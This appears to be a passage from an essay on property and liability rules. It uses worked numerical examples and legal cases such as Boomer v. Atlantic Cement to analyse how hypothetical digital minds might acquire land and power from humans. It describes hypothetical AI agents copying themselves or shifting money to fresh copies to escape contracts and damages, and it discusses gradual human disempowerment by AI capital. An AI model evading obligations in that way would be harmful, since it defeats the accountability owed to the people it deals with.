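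Fast communication does not guarantee a stable agreement either. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes an old objection to Coase, that three or more parties may never settle because somebody can always offer some of the others a better deal. Suppose a buyer will pay a $300,000 premium for any two of three adjoining plots, owned by Ann, Bob and Carl. Ann and Bob agree to sell together and take $150,000 each. Carl, who would get nothing, offers Bob $200,000 of the premium to sell with him instead, and Ann then makes Carl a better offer. The third owner can always break up an agreement between the other two. Coase replied that such examples had not changed his views. In practice, a binding contract would end the offers.

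However, it may be hard to hold an AI agent to an agreement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that people can start and terminate AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose and its promises may not bind it. The paper therefore tests contracts that agents negotiate and carry out themselves. If a digital claimant could sign a contract, move its money to a fresh copy and shut down the original, the family would want payment before it transferred the property.

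A reader who replied to Krier on the Cosmos Institute's blog worried that a world of contracts for everything would favour people with the best agents, who would be the rich, and that agents might differ in intelligence far more than humans do. On inequality, Krier argues that agents will become cheap, as phones have, and that governments could provide everybody with a basic one, much as they provide public defenders. This is a reasonable answer when the other party is a wealthy human using similar software, but it is less reassuring when the other party is a digital mind, which might be able to devote far more computing power to the negotiation than a public agent could.

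AI agents are likely to help most where the buyer can do without any particular seller. An AI developer who finds one novelist too expensive can license another, but a buyer who needs all of Guidacres cannot leave out the parcel in the middle. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) envisages agents that find authors, negotiate licences and enforce them, but warns that they could cause new market failures. Evidence on how agents bargain for real people is still scarce. The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* announces a large live experiment in cooperation between agents, and notes that most earlier ones used synthetic environments.

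### Twenty lawsuits and no bargains

Making negotiation easy helps little if the parties refuse to negotiate. If Coase's result described real disputes, then when a court gave a right to the party who valued it less, the loser would often buy it. The legal scholar Ward Farnsworth (1999), in *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, looked for such deals in 20 nuisance cases by asking the lawyers what happened after the ruling.

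He found no bargaining in any of them. The lawyers also thought there would have been none if the other side had won. They said the parties disliked each other too much and did not think of the disputed rights as things to trade for cash. They did not attribute the lack of bargaining to the time or expense of negotiating.

The study covers only 20 cases, so even in a random sample, finding no bargains would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in seven. The sample was not random, since neighbours who can make a deal seldom litigate all the way to judgment. The courts may also have given every right to the party who valued it more, leaving nothing to gain from a sale. And the lawyers were guessing when they said what would have happened after the opposite judgment.

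Farnsworth's findings still count against the hope that AI agents would make compulsion unnecessary. Agents could spare hostile neighbours from meeting, which might help with the animosity, but they would not help with an owner who thinks it is wrong to sell the family home to a machine, unless they changed her mind.

It is less clear that her refusal is a problem. *The Economics of Enmity* quotes the legal scholar Eric Posner, who argues that money damages are the better remedy when a nuisance causes anger, and that injunctions are better when emotions are unlikely to interfere with bargaining. Applied to digital minds, this would mean forcing sales on the owners who resented them most. But suppose an owner would sell to a human for $600,000 and to a digital mind only for $3 million. If the digital mind would pay at most $2 million, a forced sale would create no surplus. Posner's argument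 works only if anger keeps her from making a sale she would prefer on reflection. *The Economics of Enmity* calls enmity an engine of misery but also a natural and possibly healthy reaction to wrongs, which suggests that a court should not automatically disregard it.

### Priced out with nothing taken

Rising property taxes can force a homeowner to sell even if he has the right to refuse any offer. Suppose a man earns $30,000 a year and owns a $100,000 house, on which he pays a 1% property tax, or $1,000 a year. If digital minds start buying land nearby and his house rises in value to $5 million, his tax becomes $50,000, which is more than he earns. He cannot pay it, so he has to sell. The sale makes him a multimillionaire, but he loses his home even though every buyer respected his rights.

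He could stay in town by spending $2.5 million on a house half as good, paying $25,000 a year in tax and investing the remaining $2.5 million, which would bring in $125,000 a year at a 5% return. To live in a house like the old one, he would probably have to pay $300,000 a year in rent to an owner who expected a 5% return on $5 million and passed on the tax. His wages and the return on his own $5 million would come to $280,000, which would not cover the rent.

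A different tax law could keep him in the house. If all property in the town had risen fiftyfold, a tax rate of 0.02% would raise as much money as before, and his bill would still be $1,000. The town could also let him postpone payment until he sold the house or died. Thirty years of unpaid tax at $50,000 a year would come to $1.5 million without interest, or 30% of the value of the house. But the town might need the extra revenue, because its own costs for land, power and wages might have risen too.

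Families without land are not even compensated by becoming rich. Suppose a household has $100,000 in the bank and spends $10,000 a year on food and electricity. Its savings would last ten years at today's prices. If bidding by digital minds raised those prices tenfold, the household would still own every dollar, but its savings would last only one year. Shares in farms and power companies would have protected it better than cash, since they would probably have gained value as food and electricity prices rose.

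### The landed aristocracy

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that owning the capital that digital minds work with would not protect humans from being priced out for long, even if humans owned all capital at the start and everything proceeded peacefully. Such ownership might at first let humans live on the returns, even if nobody wanted to hire them.

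The argument, published on a personal blog on 12 May 2024, compares humans to the landed aristocrats of Europe. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, the aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed enormous investment. They should have been perfectly placed to profit, but within one or two centuries they were at best a minor force.

Beren gives several reasons. The new capital was factories, railways and mines, which earned far more than farmland. Landowners could in principle have invested in all of it, but most of the growth came from new firms, some of which began with a small loan and expanded by reinvesting their profits. Landowners also lost their power to charge for everything their land made possible. They knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer almost the entire surplus as rent. They did not know what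 a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. AI agents that could own property might build up capital in the same way, from profits that human investors failed to capture. Long before humans lost their shares, they might also lose control of companies whose AI managers they could not understand.

Beren observes that if even 1% of the value from each round of growth goes to newcomers, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. How fast it shrinks depends heavily on the percentage. Suppose humans start with all capital and the economy repeatedly doubles. If newcomers capture 1% of the gains on human capital in each doubling, humans still own half of everything after 138 doublings, when the economy would be more than 10^41 times its original size. If newcomers capture half the gains, humans own 5.6% after ten doublings. Beren thinks established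 owners today probably receive less than half of new value, which would make the decline at least that fast.

After those ten doublings, humans would also be 58 times as rich as at the start. Beren accepts this and expects that most people could live much better than today while their share of the economy approached zero. How much better they could live depends on prices. If the price of building land rose 1,024-fold, in proportion to the economy, people with 58 times as much money could buy only about an eighteenth as much land as before. Those who had never sold their land would still own it, provided they could pay the tax.

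The human share of capital could shrink even without leakage if digital owners save more than humans do. Suppose all capital earned 5% a year, and humans spent 3% of their capital each year while digital owners spent nothing. Human capital would then halve relative to digital capital about every 24 years.

Others expect relative positions to freeze. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the argument that everybody will have roughly equally good AI investment advisers, so all existing fortunes will grow at the same rate. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, gives a reason to doubt this: the best investments are increasingly private. In his example, an ordinary American could not buy directly into the AI company xAI through a retirement account, but the sultan of Oman could. This supports Beren's point about new firms.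 Trammell's main concern is inequality among owners, which he expects to become extreme under full automation unless governments tax capital heavily and progressively across the world. Most humans own little capital, so even if humans kept their share, only a few would live like aristocrats.

The historical evidence for the comparison with aristocrats is limited. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, and mentioned the French royals, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty. But those dynasties fell to revolution, war and political upheaval, so they are weak evidence about owners whose rights everybody respects. The relevant cases are the many countries where, according to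 Beren, aristocrats declined peacefully, but the post gives no figures on how much land or wealth they kept.

Another commenter argued that humans would keep most of their capital if AI systems reliably served them. It would be as if the aristocrats had owned some share of the capital and the same share of industrialists and workers had worked to enrich them. Such AI systems would pass their profits on to their human owners and tell them what the new factories were worth. Beren's own remedy is to prevent autonomous AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially from emerging. That would decide who may hold entitlements, and it would exclude digital minds from ownership however strong their moral claims.

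Some people do not think a peaceful decline would be bad. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses Beren's comparison to illustrate how humans and AIs might come to share power. A commenter on LessWrong took a similar view, noting that many individual aristocrats gained from industry even as their class lost its dominance. Another commenter asked whether he could then have all of the first commenter's stuff.

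The comparison also depends on what the newcomers need. Factories produced a great deal of wealth on very little land, so landowners could not charge them much for it. Digital minds might need vast amounts of electricity and places to generate it. If so, and if digital minds respected property, human owners of land and power plants would be more like feudal landlords than nineteenth-century ones. They could charge high rents for as long as the digital minds could not get land and power elsewhere.

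## Liability rules: transfer at an officially set price

Under a liability rule, human landowners could not charge digital minds high rents for scarce land, because a digital mind could take a plot by paying the official price. The rule could put land to better or worse use, depending on how the official price compares with what the land is worth to the owner and to the digital mind.

### An option to buy

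A liability rule works like a call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a fixed price. Let *v* be what a home is worth to its holder, *w* what it is worth to the claimant, and *D* the official price. The claimant takes the home when *w* is greater than *D*, because it gains the difference. But the transfer creates a surplus only when *w* is greater than *v*, and the claimant has no reason to consider *v* because it does not affect the price the claimant pays.

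Two kinds of error can result:

- In a wasteful taking, *v* is greater than *w*, and *w* is greater than *D*. The claimant takes a home that is worth more to the holder, which destroys *v* − *w*.
- In a missed transfer, *D* is greater than *w*, and *w* is greater than *v*. The claimant leaves the home alone although it values the home more than the holder does, which forgoes *w* − *v*.

Krauss (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on the two rules, gives an example of the first error. A polluter causes $120,000 of harm and could stop polluting for $100,000. A judge ignores the victim's personal attachment to the property and sets damages at $90,000. The polluter saves $10,000 by paying damages instead of stopping, but the victim is left $30,000 short, so together they are $20,000 worse off.

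A missed transfer is easier to correct than a wasteful taking. If a home is worth $80,000 to its holder and $110,000 to a claimant, the claimant will not take it at an official price of $120,000, but the two can still agree on $95,000. The holder can also prevent a wasteful taking by bargaining, but only by paying the claimant not to take the home.

The option to buy at the official price is valuable even before anyone uses it. Suppose a home is worth $100,000 to its holder and the official price is also $100,000. A digital mind does not yet know whether the site will be worth $300,000 or nothing to it next year, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The right to wait and see is worth $100,000 to it on average, because it has a 50% chance of gaining $200,000. On a financial market it would have to buy that right, but under a liability rule it gets the right free from the holder, who has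 to live with the uncertainty.

### Three homes

Pat, Quinn and Ruth own similar houses on the same street. Pat's house is worth $80,000 to him, Quinn's is worth $100,000 to her, and Ruth's is worth $180,000 to her because she grew up in it. A court cannot tell how attached each owner is, so it sets the official price at their average valuation, $120,000.

Suppose a digital mind values each house at 150. It takes all three and gains 30 on each. The transfers from Pat and Quinn create surpluses of 70 and 50, but the transfer from Ruth destroys 30 in value because she values her house more than the digital mind does. If it needed the owners' consent, it would buy only from Pat and Quinn.

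Now suppose the digital mind values each house at 1,000. All three transfers are efficient, and the owners receive 360 in total for houses that were worth 360 to them. But Ruth still receives 60 less than her house was worth to her, while Pat receives 40 more and Quinn 20 more. The digital mind keeps the entire surplus of 2,640.

Under a property rule, the digital mind would have to buy the houses. If it split the surplus equally with each owner, it would pay Pat 540, Quinn 550 and Ruth 590. The same three houses would change hands, but the owners would gain a total of 1,320.

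This table shows what each party gains or loses, assuming that nobody bargains over the takings under the liability rule:

| | Liability rule, *w* = 150 | Property rule, *w* = 150 | Liability rule, *w* = 1,000 | Property rule, *w* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat | +40 | +35 | +40 | +460 |
| Quinn | +20 | +25 | +20 | +450 |
| Ruth | −60 | 0 | −60 | +410 |
| Digital mind | +90 | +60 | +2,640 | +1,320 |
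| Total | +90 | +120 | +2,640 | +2,640 |

When digital minds value nearly everything far more than its human holders do, and bargaining works, the choice of rule mainly affects who gets the surplus and has little effect on who ends up with the holdings. As the digital mind's valuation rises from 150 to 1,000, the owners' combined gain rises from 60 to 1,320 under the property rule but stays at zero under the liability rule.

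The official price also stops serving its original purpose. At a valuation of 150, a price of 120 at least deters claimants who want the houses less than the average owner does. At 1,000, any official price below 1,000 leads to the same three transfers. A price of zero would cost the owners 360, a price of 180 would leave none of them worse off, and a price of 560 would give them the same total gain as equal bargaining, 1,320. These prices are equally efficient, so the choice between them is purely about distribution, and it matters a great deal who controls the body that makes it.

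Public bodies already consider distribution when they set compensation. Calabresi and Melamed observe that awards for accidents and compulsory purchase have clearly varied with society's distributive goals, and are hard to explain as attempts to match the victim's selling price. A legislature could therefore use a liability rule to give human owners a large share of the surplus. But a price of 560 would deter a digital mind that valued the houses at 500, even though all three transfers would still be efficient. To set a generous price without deterring such buyers, officials would have to know roughly how much each claimant would gain, and claimants would have a strong incentive to understate it.

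The equal split is an assumption, and cheap alternative sites would reduce the owners' share, as they would for the family's two acres. If equally good sites cost 200 each, Pat, Quinn and Ruth would gain at most 240 in total, which is still more than they would gain under the liability rule.

### If bargaining can fail

The condition that bargaining works is demanding. Suppose that the digital mind values each house at 1,000 and that negotiations under the property rule fail nine times out of ten. The average surplus under that rule falls from 2,640 to 264, so an economist who looked only at the total would strongly prefer the liability rule. Each owner would still be better off under the property rule, which gives them a veto. On average, Pat would gain 46 under the property rule rather than 40 under the liability rule, Quinn would gain 45 rather than 20, and Ruth would gain 41 rather than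 lose 60.

Bargaining can also take place under a liability rule. If the digital mind values Ruth's house at $150,000, taking it would earn the mind $30,000 and cost Ruth $60,000, so she could offer the mind $45,000 not to take it. She would then keep the house, as she would under a property rule. Hylton (2006) reports in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again* that the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell concluded from Coase's result that the two rules leave a holding with the same party whenever bargaining succeeds. But Ruth would have paid $45,000 to stay in her own house, and the payment would not bind the next claimant.

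Hylton accepts Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning about bargaining but still prefers property rules when transaction costs are low, because only property rules protect the value that owners themselves place on their things. Without that protection, he argues, people go to court more, invest less in what they own and spend more on guarding it. When the parties can easily meet but often fail to agree, he would compare these costs with the gains lost when deals fail. In his example, a failed deal would have brought two people $20 each, while lawsuits and insecurity under a liability rule would cost $100, so the property rule is better.

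Hylton's test would increasingly favour the liability rule as digital minds grew richer, unless the costs of insecurity rose just as fast. In the three-house example, failed negotiations under a property rule lose $120,000 when the digital mind values each house at $150,000, and $2.64 million when it values each at $1 million. The owners would receive none of the extra gain that justified taking their houses.

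### Damages set at average harm

The strongest economic argument for liability rules applies when the parties cannot bargain beforehand. In *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, Kaplow and Shavell (1996) seek to explain why the law usually responds to pollution and car accidents with damages but requires consent before anyone takes another person's possessions. Pollution and accidents are externalities, or effects on people outside a transaction. Kaplow and Shavell find that liability rules do better than property rules for some important externalities, even when courts have only limited information about the harm.

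Hylton explains the result with bicycles that sell for $75. Half the owners would accept $65 for theirs, and the other half would want $85. Half the potential takers value a bicycle at $100 and half at $25. Takers meet owners at random and cannot negotiate with them.

If the law forbids taking bicycles, nobody gains or loses. If the law lets people take them for nothing, each keen taker adds $25 of value on average and each indifferent taker destroys $50. If takers must pay $75, only the keen ones take bicycles, so the liability rule adds $25 for each keen taker and destroys nothing, even though the court never learns what any particular bicycle was worth to its owner.

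The same reasoning works for other figures. If a court knows only the average harm, an activity is worthwhile on average when the person doing it gains more than that amount. A complete ban stops some worthwhile activities, and complete freedom permits some wasteful ones. If the court sets damages equal to the average harm, each person will compare their own gain, which they know and the court does not, with the best available estimate of the harm.

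This requires several assumptions:

- The parties cannot bargain. If they could, they might reach an efficient result under any rule.
- The award is correct on average, even if it is wrong in individual cases.
- Those who cause harm know what they gain from the activity and actually pay the damages.
- They do not disproportionately harm the people who lose the most.

The last assumption could easily fail for houses. Suppose a digital mind values Ruth's house at 150 because it has the best site on the street, which is also partly why Ruth loves it. If the digital mind has no use for the other two houses, it takes only hers. The official price of 120 was right on average for the street, but the only taking that occurs is wasteful.

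This problem disappears when an activity affects everybody at once. Suppose that instead of taking the houses, the digital mind installs a noisy cooling system that does 80 of harm to Pat, 100 to Quinn and 180 to Ruth. If it must pay each of them 120, it pays 360 in total, which equals the total harm. It will run the system only if it gains more than 360, so it makes the efficient choice even though the court has misjudged the harm to each neighbour and Ruth is still undercompensated.

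Krauss doubts that official prices are right even on average. Courts typically award the market price, and he argues that this understates what a house is worth to an owner who has chosen not to sell at that price. He objects that Kaplow and Shavell simply assume the judge's best estimate is fairly accurate. He quotes a 1927 case about the pollution of a summer home, in which Judge Learned Hand denied that a country residence fitted out to suit its owner's fancy was worth what it had cost.

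If Krauss is right, it is too optimistic to assume an official price of 120 for each of the three houses. If similar houses sell for 120, Pat and Quinn should have sold already. Suppose instead that the market price is 80 and the court awards that amount. A digital mind that values each house at 90 would now take all three. It would create a surplus of 10 on Pat's house, but destroy 10 on Quinn's and 90 on Ruth's. A digital mind that values each house at 1,000 would still make only efficient transfers, but the owners would receive a total of 240 for houses worth 360 to them.

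Krauss also doubts that it is usually cheaper for a court to assess harm than for the parties to negotiate. If both are very difficult, neither rule is likely to give an efficient result. He suggests that fairness and people's attachment to what they own might then favour property rules.

### The cement plant near Albany

The best-known case of a court replacing a property rule with a liability rule is *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co*. According to the trial judge, Herzberg (1967), the company spent more than $40 million on a plant in Coeymans, New York, before it began producing cement there in September 1962. Neighbouring landowners complained of dust and excessive blasting and asked the court to stop both.

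New York's established rule favored them. If a nuisance did substantial damage, the courts would issue an injunction ordering it to stop, even if stopping would cost far more than the damage. In an earlier case, the courts had granted a farmer an injunction against a pulp mill worth over $1 million that polluted his stream, counting damage of $100 a year as substantial.

The state's highest court abandoned that rule by four votes to one in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, where Bergan (1970) wrote for the majority. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there. The trial court had put the total permanent damage to the seven plaintiffs at $185,000. Bergan ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid them permanent damages, and left the trial court free to recalculate the amount.

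The figures resemble those of the three houses at a valuation of 1,000. The $45 million is what the company had invested, which may differ from what it would have lost by closing. If closing would have cost it the full amount, neighbours who held an injunction and split the surplus equally with the company would have received about $22.6 million, or $3.2 million each. The plant would probably have stayed open under either rule, but under the liability rule the neighbours received about $26,000 each on the trial court's figures.

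Bergan considered an injunction that would give the company 18 months to eliminate the dust or close. He rejected this partly because the threat of closure would put growing pressure on the company to settle with the neighbours. He also thought a solution would have to come from research by the whole cement industry, which one company could not control. Closing a single plant because the industry had failed to solve the problem in 18 months would have been hard to justify.

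Judge Jasen, who dissented, would have set the 18-month deadline. He objected that the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong" by letting the company harm its neighbours for a fee. He argued that the state constitution allowed compulsory transfers only for public use, and that the plant served the company's private interest. He also pointed out that the company knew about the neighbours when it started production. Atlantic Cement had to pay the older occupants to put up with the dust, whereas Del Webb, the newcomer in the Arizona feedlot case, had to pay the older occupant to leave.

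The judges also disagreed about whether damages would encourage cleaner production. Bergan expected the risk of having to pay to spur cement companies to do research. Jasen replied that a company would have no reason to improve once it had paid permanent damages. Each was right about a different stage. The prospect of damages gives the owner of a new plant a reason to reduce the dust before anybody sues, but that reason disappears once the owner has made a single payment for all future dust. Suppose a filter that costs $10,000 would prevent $50,000 of future harm. A company will install it if it has to pay for the harm each year, but not if it has already bought a permanent right to pollute.

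A one-time payment for permanent harm would be a particularly bad bargain for the neighbours of a digital claimant that keeps growing. The payment in *Boomer* was for a servitude, a lasting burden on the land that also prevents later owners from claiming damages. If a court sold a data centre a permanent right to make noise without specifying how much, the data centre could expand tenfold without paying any more. Annual damages, or a servitude with a noise limit, would avoid this.

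The settlements in *Boomer* give some support to the idea that people can bargain once a court has agreed to set a price. *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1972), the New York Supreme Court's trial-level decision on damages, records that the company settled with the Boomers after "lengthy and patient negotiations" and later with the Meilaks, leaving only the Kinley claim for the judge to price. Farnsworth, by contrast, found no bargaining after judgment in 20 nuisance cases. But the remaining question in *Boomer* was how much the company owed, and both sides knew that a judge would decide if they did not. Calabresi and Melamed make the same point about accident claims, which people settle largely because the alternative is an official valuation.

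*Boomer* does not fit Kaplow and Shavell's argument well, because the cement company knew who its seven neighbours were and could negotiate with them. The danger was that one of them would hold out, or that all of them would demand a large share of $45 million. Rose argues that Calabresi and Melamed's analysis is based mainly on accident law, although *Boomer* appears prominently in their article. A motorist, unlike the cement company, cannot negotiate with everyone he might harm.

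### Noise, heat, grid load and risk

Digital minds would need computers, electricity and cooling, which could harm people who had never dealt with those minds. Calabresi and Melamed's discussion of pollution suggests that damages would be appropriate when many people suffer the harm, a public body can estimate it, and nobody knows in advance whether it would be cheaper to prevent it or put up with it. If officials already know that $50,000 of quieter fans would spare a town $1 million of harm, they can require the fans and save the expense of valuing each household's loss.

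Noise fits these conditions well if it reaches thousands of households. A digital mind could not realistically get everyone's consent, and a court could estimate the average harm from the fall in house prices. If the noise reaches only Pat, Quinn and Ruth, it resembles the dust in *Boomer*. The digital mind could negotiate with them, and a liability rule would mainly stop them from sharing in the digital mind's gains.

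Heat is harder to trace to a particular source. Suppose that ten data centres discharge warm water into a river, each raising the river's temperature by 0.3°C, and that the fish die if the total rise exceeds 2°C. Any six would do no harm, but all ten raise the temperature by 3°C and kill the fish. A fishery could prove its loss without being able to show which data centre caused it. The court would need a rule for dividing the damages, such as charging each data centre in proportion to the heat it discharged.

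A tax on each unit of heat would avoid having to divide the bill after the event. But Shavell points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010) that a tax works well only if it reflects everything that significantly affects the expected harm, which is usually impractical. A heat tax might have to vary with the season, the flow of the river and what lives in it. Under a liability rule, the state does not have to predict the harm, because those responsible pay for whatever harm occurs.

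That advantage depends on the victims making a claim. Suppose noise does $50 of harm a year to each of 10,000 households. The total harm is $500,000, but hardly anybody would go to court over $50. If only 100 households sued, the digital mind would pay $5,000 and would have almost no reason to buy quieter fans. Calabresi and Melamed warn that the cost of informing everyone of their rights and getting them into court may be prohibitive. A single claim on behalf of all the households would help, and so would a noise tax, even if it only roughly matched the harm.

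Damages are a suitable remedy for only one of the two ways that grid load can hurt people. In that case, a sudden surge in a digital mind's demand for power blacks out a town, and the residents lose food, heating and working hours, much as they would in an accident. The digital mind could not have negotiated with all of them beforehand, so it makes sense to charge it for the damage.

The case is different if the digital mind's steady demand merely raises the price of electricity. If households pay $10 million a year more for the same amount of power, the power companies gain what the households lose, so the price rise alone does not make society poorer. Kaplow and Shavell's argument gives no reason to charge the digital mind for it. Someone who outbids others for a house likewise owes the losing bidders nothing. Poor families would instead need protection through taxes, welfare payments or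 a guaranteed supply of electricity.

Diffuse risks most resemble the car accidents on which the economic argument is based. Suppose that a digital mind writes software for hospitals, and that each program has a small chance of failing and injuring patients. A strict property rule would require the consent of everyone who might become a patient. Calabresi and Melamed observe that such a rule for ordinary accidents would require people to buy in advance the right to knock off someone's arm or leg, and would rule out many worthwhile activities. Under a liability rule, the digital mind can sell its software without that consent but must pay for any injuries the software causes.

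But damages deter only those who can pay them. Suppose an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, an expected harm of $10 million a year. A digital mind with $1 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is at most $100,000 a year, a hundredth of the expected harm. It would go ahead for a profit of $200,000 a year, even though the activity costs other people fifty times as much on average. Its expected payment would be even lower if it could move its money to a copy of itself before the victims sued.

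A state could require the digital mind to carry $100 billion of insurance before starting the activity. An insurer would then have to estimate the risk and charge for it, and if no insurer would offer a policy, the activity could not go ahead. The state could instead charge $10 million a year in tax, but officials would have to know that the probability of harm was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Liability normally lets the state avoid making this kind of estimate for risks that nobody has much experience of.

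## Why the law protects possessions by consent and prices accidental harm

A digital mind that pays for the blackouts it causes may keep using power, but a burglar who offers to pay for what he took still goes to prison. Calabresi and Melamed say that students new to economics sometimes ask why the law doesn't just charge a robber the value of what he took. If the thing is worth more to him than to its owner, the charge looks efficient. Moral replies don't help these students much, because they start from a duty not to rob for a fixed price, and the students are asking why people should have that duty.

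### The thief who offers to pay

One economic reply is that thieves often get away. If the police catch one bicycle thief in four and a court charges him $75, a stolen bicycle costs thieves less than $19 on average. A charge of $300 would correct this by raising the average to $75. But Calabresi and Melamed would want the penalty to exceed the value of the goods even if the police caught every thief.

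Their main reason is that an official price only approximates what a thing is worth to its owner, so a thief's willingness to pay it doesn't show that he values the thing more than the owner does. A thief who values a bicycle at $80 would pay the market price of $75, even if the owner would not sell it for less than $85.

That doesn't explain why a court should punish a thief who is ready to pay for something the court can value with confidence, such as a carton of printer paper. Calabresi and Melamed answer that courts can't value things with confidence in most cases, so every penalty should include "an undefinable kicker" to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like.

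The size of this extra penalty matters a great deal when the taker is rich. In *My Response to Bork and Landsburg*, Friedman describes a property rule as one under which the legal system makes unauthorised use costly enough that people mostly avoid it. Suppose that anyone who seizes the family's two acres must pay the official price of $400,000 and a fine of $100,000. That would deter most people, but a digital mind that values the land at $2 million would simply pay the $500,000, which is $100,000 less than the land is worth to the family. If the two sides split the surplus from a sale equally, the land would sell for $1.3 million, so the digital mind would do better by buying only if taking the land cost more than that. The threat of taking it would still give the digital mind an advantage in the negotiations unless taking cost at least $2 million.

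Fines that legislators set with human offenders in mind could therefore turn a property rule into a liability rule without anybody changing the law. An order to return the land avoids this problem because it removes the gain, however large.

Drivers, like thieves, harm people without asking them first, but Calabresi and Melamed distinguish the two by what each knows beforehand. A thief knows what he will take and from whom, so he could have made an offer. A driver knows only that he is about to drive, perhaps fast, and he cannot negotiate with everyone he might hit. A polluter often knows whom he will hurt, but Calabresi and Melamed would let him pay damages instead of getting consent if holdouts and freeloaders prevent a deal and it is unclear who can avoid the harm most cheaply. Otherwise they see no efficiency reason to permit deliberate takings.

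### Takers who follow other takers

Kaplow and Shavell, who make the strongest economic case for damages after accidents, also favour property rules for possessions. According to Hylton, they argue that lawful taking would create bad incentives and lead to reciprocal takings, in which somebody who loses a car retaliates by taking the taker's car. An owner may also face a series of takers.

Ruth values her house at $180,000, and its official price is $120,000. A digital mind that values the house at $150,000 would gain $30,000 by taking it at the official price, and Ruth would lose $60,000. She can pay the digital mind $30,000 to stay away and still be $30,000 better off than if she had lost the house. If a second digital mind with the same valuation appears, paying them both costs her $60,000, as much as losing the house would. With three, she would have to pay $90,000, so she gives up. The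 house goes to a claimant that values it at $30,000 less than she does, even though each claimant would have accepted a payment to leave her alone.

Noise is less likely to cause this problem. Only people with a reason to operate nearby will make noise there, and each new noisemaker owes Ruth another payment. Anyone in the world might want her house, but she receives the official price for it only once.

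Ruth could also use the rule herself. After the digital mind takes the house, she has $120,000 but would rather have the house, so she pays the money back and retakes it. The digital mind would also rather have the house, so it takes it again. If every transfer costs $5,000 in fees and removals, twelve transfers waste $60,000, as much as Ruth had at stake.

A legislature could end this by forbidding Ruth or anyone else to take the house from the digital mind. But then the digital mind would hold the house under a property rule, the protection the law had just denied Ruth. If takings have to stop somewhere, it is hard to see why they should stop only after she has lost her home.

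### Copies and speed

Few people are likely to want one particular house, but a digital mind might be able to create more claimants in minutes by copying itself. If Ruth pays one mind $30,000 to stay away, its copy may not be bound by the agreement. Even if each copy would gain only $10 by taking the house, 6,000 of them could together demand the entire $60,000 that Ruth has at stake. Because she could foresee this, she would have little reason to pay even the first mind.

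The law could treat all copies as one person and hold each to any contract one of them signs. Ruth would then need a way to tell copies from unrelated minds with similar tastes, and unrelated minds could still form a queue.

Some claimants might only pretend to want the house. A mind that values it at $50,000 would lose $70,000 by taking it at the official price. But if Ruth cannot distinguish this mind from one that values the house at $150,000, it can collect $30,000 for leaving her alone.

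Speed would give digital minds an advantage in taking things back. Suppose Ruth needs a week to complete the paperwork to take back her house, and a digital mind that works a thousand times faster needs ten minutes. Their legal rights are identical, but Ruth has the house for only ten minutes a week. A one-year waiting period for both would give each the house half the time, but Ruth would still spend every other year out of her home.

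These problems are most wasteful when digital minds value the house slightly less than Ruth does. A mind that values it at $1 million would want $880,000 to stay away. Ruth could not afford that, but the transfer would still create a surplus. A second mind that valued the house at $900,000 could then take it from the first for $120,000. It would gain $780,000, but the transfer would destroy $100,000 of value. So rich digital minds would have their own reasons to want property rules, at least against one another.

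### Raising the price

The strongest objection to Kaplow and Shavell is that a court can change the price. Ayres and Goldbart, in *A Critique of 'Tangibility' as the Basis for Property Rules*, accept that repeated takings are a problem but argue that courts can adjust damages to encourage only efficient takings. In Ruth's case, an official price of $160,000 would deter every claimant that values the house at $150,000, no matter how many there were.

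A court that doesn't know which price to choose could let it rise with each taking. *Legal Entitlements as Auctions* explores rules that let two parties take a thing from each other at successively higher prices. Suppose the price of Ruth's house starts at $120,000 and rises by $20,000 each time. A digital mind that values the house at $150,000 takes it for $120,000, and Ruth takes it back for $140,000. The next price is $160,000, so the mind doesn't take it again. Its copies won't take it either, as long as the price doesn't reset for each new claimant. Ruth keeps her house, but she has paid the mind a net $20,000 and received nothing in return.

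If the digital mind values the house at $1 million, it will take the house again at $160,000, and Ruth gains nothing by taking it back at $180,000. She ends up with $140,000 for a house that was worth $180,000 to her. The auction gives the house to the claimant that values it most, but Ruth has to bid for something she already owned.

Ayres and Goldbart also discuss Kaplow and Shavell's other reason for treating possessions differently from pollution: an owner's and a taker's valuations of the same thing tend to be correlated, since a good roof, for example, is useful to whoever lives under it. Suppose a digital mind values each of the three houses on Ruth's street at $10,000 less than its owner does, so it values Pat's at $70,000, Quinn's at $90,000 and Ruth's at $170,000. At an official price of $120,000, it takes only Ruth's, which is wasteful because Ruth values the house at $10,000 more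 than the digital mind does.

*Correlated values in the theory of property and liability rules* (2003) replies that courts can again raise the damages. A price of $175,000 would prevent the taking. But if the digital mind valued each house at $10,000 more than its owner did, all three transfers would be efficient, and that price would block two of them. To choose the right price, the court must know whether owners or takers generally value houses more. This is much easier to find out than what each house is worth to its owner, so the reply is a serious one. Still, a court that enforces a property rule doesn't need to know what each house is worth to its owner or which side generally values houses more.

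### What strangers and courts need to know

Smith (2004), in *Property and Property Rules*, notes that most legal economists had come to favour liability rules, but the law overwhelmingly uses property rules. He explains the difference by the cost of information.

A boundary around land works as an on/off signal. A stranger needs to know only that the land isn't hers, not who owns it, whether they grow potatoes or let their children play there, or how much they enjoy it. If she enters anyway, a court doesn't have to value each use of the land to decide whether she crossed the boundary. The owner is free to choose among those uses and has the best reason to learn about them.

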